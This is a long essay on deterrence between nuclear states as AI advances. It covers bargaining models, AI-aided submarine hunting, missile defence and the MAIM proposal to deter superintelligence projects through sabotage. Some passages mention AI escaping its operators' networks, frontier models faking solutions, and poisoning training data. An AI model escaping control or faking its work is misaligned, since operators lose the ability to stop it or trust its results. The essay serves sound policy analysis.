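# Deterrence between states in an age of advanced AI, and how diplomats can share information about it

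## What deterrence is and why information matters to it

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by convincing it that acting would bring it too much harm or would probably fail. Nuclear-armed states avoid war with one another partly because each could retaliate after any attack, and partly because each knows roughly what the other can do. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken both conditions, because it might help one state find or disable another's weapons, and because outsiders have trouble judging how much military strength it adds. Governments have begun to build channels for sharing information about AI. The diplomats who use them have to decide, as their Cold War predecessors did, how much their state can tell a rival without giving that rival an advantage.

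### Punishment, denial and the second strike

Center on Law and Security (2015) defines deterrence as influencing an adversary's calculation of costs and benefits. A would-be attacker multiplies the value of what it could gain by the chance of success, subtracts the cost of attacking, and compares the result with what it would have if it didn't attack. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) distinguishes two ways a defender can change this calculation, which are denial, which lowers the attack's chance of success, and punishment, which raises its cost.

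Denial means hardening targets, hiding them, shooting down incoming attacks and keeping spares. Karl Mueller examines its drawbacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. He notes that the defender bears most of the cost in advance, and that denial deters only where attacking costs something. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and good defences cut the chance of success to 0.05. The expected gain is then 0.05, so an attack that costs 0.1 is no longer worth making, but one that costs 0.01 still is. Some ways of attacking an AI project, such as computer intrusion, cost the attacker very little.

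Punishment costs less up front, but the rival has to believe the threat, and the victim has to know whom to punish. Nuclear threats don't have to be as believable, because even a small chance of losing a city matters a great deal to a rival. Nuclear weapons also let a state hurt another's population without first defeating its army. The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, illustrates this with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the US population. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. North Korea's nuclear force now makes it quite secure against invasion.

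That security depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson (2013), *Strategic Stability*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls that the nuclear era was twelve years old before a government panel, the Gaither Committee of 1957, recognised that the US retaliatory force was not certain to survive an attack. Bombers on the ground invite attack, especially when the enemy fears that they are about to take off. The United States responded by keeping part of its bomber force in the air, retiring missiles that took too long to fuel, and relying on missiles in hardened silos and on submarines.

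Some senators asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why he was pleased that the Soviets were protecting their forces too. He answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed their own forces were vulnerable. Each side therefore gained from the safety of the other's weapons. Each side also gained when the other knew about its weapons. Schelling writes of a force's "recognized ability" to survive, and a force cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

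Strategists sought what they call strategic stability, in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or by rushing to build more arms (arms race stability). PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) credits this two-part definition to Edward Warner and counts it among the narrowest. It is close to the position Washington and Moscow took in the 1990 *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (published by The American Presidency Project). The two governments promised to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable and remove incentives for a first strike, and they listed transparency and predictability among their objectives. Michael Gerson points out in Colby and Gerson that no definition has ever won general acceptance, and Perkovich argues that the United States and China would still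 have to agree on one before it could guide their diplomacy.

### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, though security writers differ over the details. Sarah Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) requires a system that reasons, learns and plans on its own across many domains. Mueller adds that it must be able to improve itself, because enthusiasts base their predictions of explosive growth and new weapons on that ability. Fearon applies the term to present systems and anything more capable, so that his argument does not depend on the label. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Fearon regards the term as more a placeholder than a definition, since people cannot specify abilities they cannot yet conceive of. The US government in 2026 uses "super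 intelligence" more loosely, for advanced AI in general. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. It might, for example, break out of a computer network to pursue its task with less interference.

By late 2026 AI was already used in skilled jobs, and forecasters disagreed about how far away AGI was. Miles Brundage, also in Kreps and colleagues, reported in September 2025 that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, were transforming desk jobs such as programming, though they sometimes faked a solution instead of finding one. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps thought it could take 15 to 30 years. In August 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank,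 described AI as still progressing steadily. It took no position on whether AGI would arrive, but assumed it would in order to study the consequences for US–China rivalry.

### Why states fight when a deal would cost less

If rivals can deter each other and war is destructive, it is not obvious why they would ever fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave the answer that most later work starts from. Whatever settlement a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach such an agreement, as well as why a government expected to gain from fighting.

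Fearon illustrates the point with a small model. States A and B divide something worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and each side loses *c* whatever the outcome. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. Any division that gives A a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* leaves both better off than war. The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that the prize can be split. He thinks the prize can be split in most disputes, because states can add money or trade one issue against another.

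That leaves two main explanations for war between rational states. One is that states cannot make binding promises to each other. A state that is growing stronger may be unable to commit to restraint later, which can tempt its rival into a preventive attack. A large advantage to striking first creates a related problem. Suppose A wins with probability *f* if it attacks first and *s* if B does. Once *f* − *s* exceeds 2*c*, every peaceful division leaves at least one side tempted to attack. This is crisis instability, and second-strike capability works against it by making *c* enormous. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves, but he thinks they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems more likely to lead to war.

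The other explanation is that governments have private information and a reason to misstate it. Each knows things about its forces and resolve that its rivals do not. If they pooled what they knew, they would find the deal. But each also wants a good share of the prize, so it has reason to exaggerate its strength or its will to fight. It may also have reason to hide its strength, if revealing it would spoil a plan of attack.

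In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was accurate but had little effect. Three days earlier, Germany's secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that there was certain to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon argues that a statement is credible only if making it has consequences that a less determined state would not accept. Mobilising troops meets this condition, but it can cause the war it was meant to prevent.

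Japan in 1904 had the opposite problem. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances therefore added up to more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew better how much its own army had improved. But it could not use this knowledge in negotiations, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe mere claims, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

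### A hidden AI advantage, in numbers

The same thing happens if a secret AI system takes the place of Japan's intelligence service. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war, whoever wins. B believes that A would win with probability 0.5, so B expects 0.4 from fighting and will concede at most 0.6. But A's secret AI system raises its real chance of winning to 0.8, so A expects 0.7 from fighting and will accept nothing less. No deal is acceptable to both, even though by fighting they would lose a total of 0.2 that they could have shared.

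The two sides cannot agree because their estimates differ by 0.3, which is more than the combined cost of war. Had war cost each side 0.3, B would have conceded up to 0.8 and A would have settled for 0.5, so they could have reached a deal despite the same misjudgement. War between nuclear powers is normally costly enough that even very large errors would not rule out a deal. The danger grows if one side comes to think that AI lets it escape retaliation, because it then expects war to cost it less.

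War can also follow when B suspects that A has the system but cannot be sure. Suppose B can make one final offer. An offer of 0.7 satisfies A either way and leaves B with 0.3. An offer of 0.4 satisfies A only if A lacks the system, in which case B keeps 0.6. If A has the system, the low offer leads to war and B gets 0.1. B does better on average with the low offer unless it thinks the chance that A has the system is above 0.6. Powell (2006) describes this choice in general terms as a trade-off between risk and return, in which offering more makes war less likely.

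If A could prove its strength, and nothing else changed, B would concede up to 0.9 and the two could settle anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. An announcement alone would not convince B, because an A with no such system would gain by making the same one. A demonstration detailed enough to convince B may also let B copy the system or find a counter to it. If B's countermeasures brought A's chance of winning back to 0.5 before the two signed a deal, the best A could get would be 0.6, worse than the 0.7 it expected from fighting with its secret intact. If the two always settle in the middle of the range, A gains from disclosure only when its chance of winning stays above 0.7 afterwards, which means keeping more than two-thirds of its advantage.

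Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI makes this harder than missiles did, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see progress in data, code and private computing clusters. She concludes that uncertainty about rivals is a greater danger than the technology itself, and that fast, visible progress would be safer than slow, secret progress. Brundage thinks speed is also dangerous, because it rewards those who cut corners on safety. He also thinks less is hidden than she does, because the largest systems need so much specialised hardware that governments can roughly estimate a rival's computing power. But they cannot tell from the hardware what a rival is using it for or how good its methods are.

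A may also misjudge its own strength, which the worked example assumes it knows. Nobody has tested advanced AI in a war between great powers, so two staffs with identical facts could reach different estimates. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning and leaves them out of his theory. They matter in practice because leaders act on what they believe, and Mueller argues that beliefs about AI will affect stability more than the actual rate of progress will.

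### What a diplomat might pass on

Four kinds of information would help in situations like these: capabilities, intentions, accidents and safety methods. Each has a price.

Information about capabilities bears on *p*, the chance of winning, and could narrow the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 in the example. But sharing it gives away the advantage itself, and perhaps the location of things worth attacking. As a compromise, Kreps proposes that states share test results and the scale of training runs but keep the design and the data secret. She concedes that a state that shares information while its rival does not may end up worse off.

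Intentions cover what a state would fight over, how it plans to use a system, and when it plans to release one. They matter even when both sides agree about *p*, because A may still demand too much if it misjudges how much B is willing to suffer, as Fearon shows. Brundage suggests telling other governments before major model releases or jumps in capability. Disclosing intentions limits a state's freedom of action. A state that draws an exact red line commits itself to a response its leaders may later regret and, as Mueller observes, shows the rival how close it can safely come. Statements of intent are also easy to make, so rivals disbelieve them, as they did Russia's warning in 1914.

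States also have a reason to report accidents, which Fearon's model does not cover because it assumes that states choose their wars. Suppose state A loses control of an AI system, which then breaks into state B's networks. B sees an intrusion from A's territory and has to guess whether A ordered it. If A promptly tells B what happened, B has a reason to wait before retaliating. But A then admits that the system exists and that its safeguards failed, and may also show B where the weakness is. B may not believe A either, since a deliberate attacker would also claim that the intrusion was an accident. Kreps recommends that governments agree in advance on how to respond when AI systems misfire.

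Safety methods are techniques for keeping AI under its operators' control and out of the hands of thieves. Sharing them makes accidents less likely and follows McNamara's reasoning that A is safer when B's systems are sound. Brundage argues in Kreps and colleagues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains if the other loses control of its AI, just as each would on the whole prefer the other's nuclear command to be secure. Yet a method that makes AI more reliable also makes it more useful to an army, so A may be helping B to field weapons sooner. If A shares a security design, B also learns what A's own defences look like. On this last point, Brundage replies that good AI security may be too hard to build without open testing by outside experts, in which case both states would have strong protection or neither would.

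## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

To escape retaliation, a state would need a counterforce strike, an attack on its rival's nuclear weapons before they can be used, that destroyed almost all of them. Missile silos have known positions, so the rival's ability to launch a second strike depends mostly on submarines at sea, mobile missile trucks, the difficulty of shooting missiles down, and NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), the sensors, links and people through which an order to fire would travel.

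Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think these protections will probably hold, and explain why in a podcast interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (Rodriguez, 2026). Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) that a state with a large enough lead in AI could overcome the protections in the 2030s.

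### Finding submarines

Navies find submerged submarines mainly by sound, because seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio energy. They listen for machinery and propellers (passive sonar) or send out pulses and listen for echoes (active sonar). Passive sonar gives a direction but no reliable distance. Active sonar is so loud that a submarine usually hears it from far beyond the range at which the sonar can detect the submarine, and can steer away. Navies can also look for fainter signs, such as the hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field and the surface wake, which radar satellites can sometimes detect.

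AI could help by combining these clues. In the most plausible scenario Winter-Levy can construct, software merges data from thousands of sensors, finds patterns that analysts would miss, and works with underwater drones that patrol continuously. Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) why this is hard. Searching a large area means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a faint signal is a target or noise. Software that made a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms an hour, in a sea that may hold five missile submarines. With a tenth of that error rate, it would still raise 10 an hour, or 240 a day. Operators can reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive, but then it misses quiet submarines. Above a certain density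 of false alarms, tracking software loses its targets even with unlimited computing power.

Real contacts also cause confusion. Finabel (2026), a European military organisation, points out that passive sonar cannot reliably tell missile submarines from other kinds. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. A less reassuring article from City St George's, a London university, argues that every gain in AI modelling shrinks the obstacles created by the ocean's layers and seabed. Better models should correct for distortions that follow known physics, but they can't predict random noise, which Stefanick identifies as the limit.

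Searches also take time. A moving submarine can enter water the hunter has already searched, so the chance of finding it rises ever more slowly and never reaches 100 percent. In the standard model the chance is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *t* is the time spent searching and *T* is the time one complete sweep would take. Stefanick applies this kind of model to ten attack submarines hunting five missile submarines. In 180 days they have a 77 percent chance of finding all five, or about 95 percent for each one. In 60 days the chance of finding all five is only about 10 percent. Ten is a fifth of the attack submarines the United States had in 2022, and in a war its navy would want them for many other tasks.

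It is quicker to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines this way, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that advantage over Russia or China.

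Countermeasures are easier to install than ocean-wide surveillance because the defender can work close to home. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, nearby seas protected by their ships, aircraft and sensors. If seabed sensors are twice as likely on any day to detect a hunting submarine as it is to detect its target, the defender will detect first two times out of three. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can lead its pursuer across those sensors. Decoys can be as simple as a recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker. Underwater drones might take over some of the hunting, but most lack the endurance to follow a submarine for long, and they risk revealing themselves when they communicate. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years.

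Pimpale instead imagines searching from space, using radar satellites to spot wakes and laser satellites to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Drones would follow whatever the satellites find, and AI would make all of this cheap enough to build in large numbers. But Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track submarines moving slowly at great depth, and even a thousand satellites would not help if those submarines produce no detectable signal.

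### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks. Cameras, radar and radio intercepts can reveal these trucks, and radar works at night and through cloud. AI has better prospects of finding them than of finding missiles at sea. US agencies probably collect more data than their analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives software good examples to learn from. Winter-Levy thinks AI could make the area an attacker has to search and bombard orders of magnitude smaller.

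The attacker needs to know where the truck will be when the weapon lands. On open ground, a truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 310 square kilometres. After 30 minutes the area is nine times as large. Roads and terrain rule out much of it, but doubling the truck's speed still quadruples the area.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that the United States and others were becoming better able to attack mobile missiles. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) objected that scholars vastly underestimate how hard these missiles are to track because they assume crews will operate the launch trucks badly. Crews can move in short bursts when satellites have a poor view, and hide in tunnels or under bridges. Lalwani adds cheap measures such as netting over roads and decoy trucks. A state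 with 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys would force an attacker to follow and strike 500 vehicles. In a crisis, the defender could also attack the satellites, though that would be far more provocative.

These measures help only if the mobile launchers are out of their garrisons. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that Russia and China keep theirs parked in peacetime, when most of their submarines are also in port. A surprise attacker would then need to find only the few submarines at sea. Keeping more forces dispersed would remove much of this vulnerability without any new technology, but it would require more crews and cause more wear and more accidents.

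### Why high odds against each weapon are not enough

An attacker who is likely to find each weapon may still be unlikely to find them all. If the attacker finds each of 5 submarines at sea with probability 0.9, and the searches are independent, it finds all of them 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). With 10 submarines, the figure is 35 percent. Launchers are more numerous, and an attacker that destroys each of 100 with probability 0.95 destroys them all only 0.6 percent of the time. On average, 5 survive. For a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, it would need to destroy each one with a probability of about 0.999.

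This reassuring arithmetic relies on a weak assumption, that an attacker's success against one submarine is independent of its success against the others. Submarines of one class share a design, so a sensor that exposes one may expose the rest. In every row of this table, the attacker has a 0.9 chance of success against any single submarine, and only the correlation between those outcomes changes.

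| How the searches are linked | Finds all 5 | Finds all 10 | Finds none of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds or fails on its own | 59% | 35% | 0.001% |
| A new method has a 50% chance of exposing every submarine; if it fails, older methods find each with probability 0.8 | 66% | 55% | 0.016% |
| A new method has a 90% chance of exposing every submarine; if it fails, the attacker finds none | 90% | 90% | 10% |

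In the last case, the defender gains nothing by building more submarines of the same kind, but the attacker now runs a one in ten risk that the entire fleet survives. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and nobody can rehearse a simultaneous strike on a whole fleet.

An attacker that learned to find submarines would still have to deal with the launchers. If it had a 90 percent chance of success against the submarines and a 0.6 percent chance against the launchers, its chance of success against both would be about 0.5 percent, assuming the two were independent. But Pimpale expects the same radar satellites to find both, so success against one would make success against the other more likely. A defender is therefore safer with several kinds of force that don't share a weakness than with more of one kind.

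### Disabling the command network

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The US network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, command aircraft and radio links. Some command bunkers in other countries lie 700 metres underground, and AI does not make them easier to destroy. Software is a more promising target because much of it is old and almost certainly has flaws. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find such flaws. He thinks an attacker could use them to confuse or delay a response, but doubts that AI could hack early-warning systems outright.

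Winter-Levy also regards cyberattack as the most likely way for AI to weaken command networks, but he sees serious obstacles. The attacker would have to stay undetected inside a closely guarded network for a long time. It couldn't test its malware there, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack, so it would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete intelligence. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the flaws an attacker would exploit, and they keep backup systems that run on different software or none.

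Some arrangements for retaliation would work even if the communications network failed. British submarine commanders who conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed their country open a letter from the prime minister, which may instruct them to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed its leadership. Pimpale thinks that an attacker could interrupt communications with submarines for a time, but that extra buried cables would protect the links to silos at low cost.

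A cyberattack would therefore mainly give other parts of the strike more time. An extra hour might help against missile silos, but in a submarine search whose first complete sweep takes 60 days, it would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of finding each boat.

### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete strike by intercepting the missiles that survive it. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, radars follow the missile, and an interceptor tries to hit it, within the 30 minutes or less that a land-based missile takes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. AI could predict a missile's path more quickly, help design lighter interceptors, and sort real warheads from decoys. But to learn the difference, it needs data on the rival's decoys, and the rival can hide or falsify that data during its own tests.

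An attacker's ability to intercept the missiles that survive its first strike depends heavily on decoys. Pimpale puts the US stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Suppose five missiles survive, each with one warhead and no decoys. The attacker can fire eight interceptors at each missile and, if the interceptors fail independently, has a 99 percent chance of stopping all five. Now suppose each missile also releases nine convincing decoys. The attacker then faces 50 objects with 44 interceptors. Even if one interceptor happened to go to each real warhead, the chance of stopping all five would be 5 percent.

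If AI solved the decoy problem, the attacker would no longer need a perfect strike. In the earlier example, the attacker destroys all 100 launchers only 0.6 percent of the time, but leaves ten or fewer about 99 percent of the time. A defence that could reliably stop ten single-warhead missiles would remove most of the danger from the surviving launchers. This is why Pimpale thinks the whole scheme depends on missile defence.

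Missile defence has always cost too much. Strategists use the cost-exchange ratio to compare what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to counter it. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker has the advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the advantage would shift to the defender. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and his article forecasts a reduction of only about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would make the two costs equal.

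Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies that spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 percent on administration, and 31 to 51 percent on production. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, costs would fall by half to two-thirds. For a tenfold reduction, it would also have to remove about 70 to 80 percent of production costs, which include welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale notes that much of the price of components is itself research and testing. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Large savings are therefore believable for some components, but this doesn't show that whole weapons would become ten times cheaper, particularly as he says his forecast does not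 depend on better robots.

Most interceptors in orbit are also over the wrong part of the earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay that falls between the two camps, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. Pimpale imagines a system of about 100,000 interceptors. At the essay's ratio, it could stop about 60 such missiles fired together from one area. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a successful strike, but not a force launched before the strike landed. Rivals could also watch the system being built and respond with more missiles or with weapons that bypass it, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is already developing.

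### What divides Pimpale from Winter-Levy and Lalwani

All three accept that no state can carry out such a strike today, and all expect the defender to respond. Much of their disagreement is about how quickly the defender could do so. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build the necessary forces. His estimate assumes AI that works like a fast, tireless colleague and does not require superintelligence. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that armed forces take longer to test and adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, and that a defender can put up netting and decoys without advanced AI. They agree that a very fast jump in AI could create a dangerous period before the defender adapts.

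Pimpale puts the US lead over China in AI at about seven months. If it stayed that size, China would reach the same level of AI long before the United States finished building. His conclusion therefore depends on the lead growing, which he thinks could happen because better AI speeds up AI research and because governments may stop secrets from leaking between companies.

Winter-Levy and Pimpale also make different assumptions about what a leading state could hide. Thousands of interceptors or sensors spread across an ocean would be visible for years. Winter-Levy concedes that better software for analysing data a state already collects might leave no outward sign, so the rival would not know that it had become vulnerable. Pimpale considers both a secret lead and a public one, much the same choice Japan faced in 1904. Secrecy keeps the rival from preparing, but the leading state then gains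 nothing unless it goes to war. A public lead could make the rival give way without a fight, though it would also prompt countermeasures.

Finally, a leader would have to accept the risk. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be of little use, because the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Pimpale's scenario is more plausible if the leader believes in damage limitation or is already at war. He adds that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese weapon.

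Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. That is some evidence of restraint, but no president then had the quick and nearly complete option that Pimpale describes. On present evidence, the stronger case is that the three largest arsenals would survive, because that option requires an unproven way of tracking submarines, very large savings and a lasting lead all at once. A lead of several years and a new sensor that the rival did not know about would together change that judgement.

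### Whose forces are most exposed

The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and those submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Stefanick estimates that this area is about ten times the size of the Russian and Chinese bastions and would take about ten times as long to search. In his example, the larger area would cut the chance of finding all five submarines within 180 days from 77 percent to about 0.1 percent. But the United States has no mobile missiles on land, so it would lose the force it relies on most if an adversary made a breakthrough in finding submarines. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US commission on China, described Chinese work on undersea drones and a programme called Transparent Oceans. He called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

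Russia spreads its nuclear weapons over silos, trucks and submarines. In 2023 it had eleven submarines that carried ballistic missiles, and the newest may be nearly as quiet as American ones. But Russia has no significant AI industry, and Pimpale expects it to rely on open models several years behind the best. It could still build decoys and tunnels, but it might be slow to notice that a rival's software had improved.

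China has fewer warheads, about 600 by the forum essay's count, and its submarines have been easier to hear. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged the Type 094 noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Stefanick reports that later versions are probably quieter, and quotes a retired US naval intelligence officer who testified in 2018 that the navy could not be certain of finding them once a crisis began. China also has strong AI of its own. According to the forum essay, the United States would therefore probably fail to disarm China, and Russia is more vulnerable in the long run despite its larger arsenal.

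Smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable if an attacker can find their hidden forces. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each submarine, it has a 90 percent chance of finding a country's whole force at sea when that force is one submarine, and a 59 percent chance when it is five. Missile defences can also intercept a small number of surviving missiles more easily. Alliances offset some of this weakness, because an attacker that struck one NATO member might have to disarm the United States, Britain and France together.

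### What fear of exposure does by itself

Governments may act on the fear of a disarming strike long before anyone can carry one out. The Carnegie Endowment's *Impact on Strategic Stability* (2018) reported that some Chinese strategists already believed the United States might be able to destroy China's whole arsenal. Armed Forces Press (2025) published a proposal to protect US retaliation by deploying mobile missiles and a national missile defence in case submarines became easier to find. Russia or China would see the same missile defence as the last capability the United States needed for a first strike.

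The most obvious response to the risk of exposure is a larger arsenal. Extra weapons help if each is independently hard to find, but much less if they share a flaw that exposes them, and the rival will probably build more in return. Kimball (2026) notes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the New START treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. Pimpale lists another response, disrupting the leading state's AI projects before its lead grows too large.

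A state that fears losing its silos may also adopt launch on warning, firing before the incoming warheads land. That makes a disarming strike harder but a false alarm more dangerous. If ten convincing false alarms occur over 50 years, and leaders have a 1 in 100 chance of firing in response to each, the chance of an accidental war over that period is about 10 percent. If fear of losing the silos raises the chance of firing to 1 in 20 for each alarm, the total rises to about 40 percent, even if neither side's weapons change.

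Delegated authority carries a similar risk. A government that expects a cyberattack on its command network can allow lower-ranking officers to fire nuclear weapons without a new order. The rival then gains less by cutting communications, but more people can start a nuclear war by misjudgement. Crews may also transmit less to avoid detection, so they know less about what is happening. The Carnegie Endowment's *Tides of Change* (2018) warns that China may feel pressure to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first if conventional forces hunt its missile submarines in a crisis, and that a change in that promise could lead its rivals to hunt the submarines harder.

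Diplomats would struggle to calm these fears by exchanging facts. A state cannot easily prove that it has no secret software for finding submarines, and a frightened rival cannot name its exposed forces without revealing them. Lalwani suggests that governments should at least be careful about describing AI as a race for a wonder weapon, and should keep communication channels open. Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, a change that would give leaders more time to check a warning. The states most afraid of a disarming strike have the strongest reason to refuse, because they expect to lose their weapons if they wait.

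## The proposal to deter a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage

A state that fears what a rival's AI could do to its nuclear deterrent might attack the AI project instead of building more weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this idea, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and the three hope this expectation will deter it from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. The proposal came out in March 2025, and critics at RAND and elsewhere soon responded.

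### From spying to missile strikes

The argument is that a state has reason to stop a rival's superintelligence project for the sake of its own survival, whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong. If the rival alone had superintelligence, it could develop weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including a way to find every submarine or intercept every missile. If it lost control of the system, other states would be in danger as well.

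"Superintelligence Strategy" mainly seeks to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. AI that assists human researchers does not count. The paper gives the example of a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. The paper also argues that a state attempting this at full speed would probably lose control of the result.

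Rivals would respond in steps. They would begin with espionage, reading researchers' messages and learning what to target. They would then turn to covert sabotage. A blackmailed employee might alter the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The results of training runs are hard to predict even without interference, so the victim might not notice. If covert sabotage failed, a rival could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it. It could then strike data centres with missiles, and finally threaten assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

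They also think that no state could protect such a project. Building data centres underground could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. For this reason they describe MAIM as the situation the great powers are already in, and they propose measures to stop it from leading to war:

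- Governments would spell out the steps of escalation in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war.
- They would improve their cyberweapons, so that they don't have to use missiles.
- They would build large data centres far from cities.
- They would agree not to fortify them, much as Washington and Moscow limited missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.
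- They would let rivals inspect data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only serves ordinary customers.
- They would keep advanced chips away from smugglers, because threats work only on people who weigh the consequences.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to last years rather than decades, while states work out better ways to check on each other.

### How sabotage differs from retaliation

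The name MAIM is modelled on "mutual assured destruction", the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other after being attacked. A nuclear power can tolerate a rival's arsenal indefinitely and needs to act only if the rival uses it, whereas under MAIM a state acts before any attack, because it believes a rival's research has become too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their September reply to critics, and compare MAIM to US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

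In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney write that nuclear retaliation is reliable because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, defenders can see it coming and know who launched it, and enough weapons survive for a devastating response. They find that MAIM lacks some of these features and may lack the others. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need all of them, since a saboteur who moves first does not have to survive an attack. That is correct, but it makes the saboteur's judgement matter more. A nuclear power has to decide whether to retaliate only if it sees missiles, while a government under MAIM has to keep judging whether research that looks normal has gone too far. If it wrongly decides that the research has, it attacks a country that was not threatening it.

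MAIM is also closer to deterrence by denial than by punishment, because sabotage mainly lowers a project's chance of success and need not cause any other harm.

### When waiting is worse than fighting

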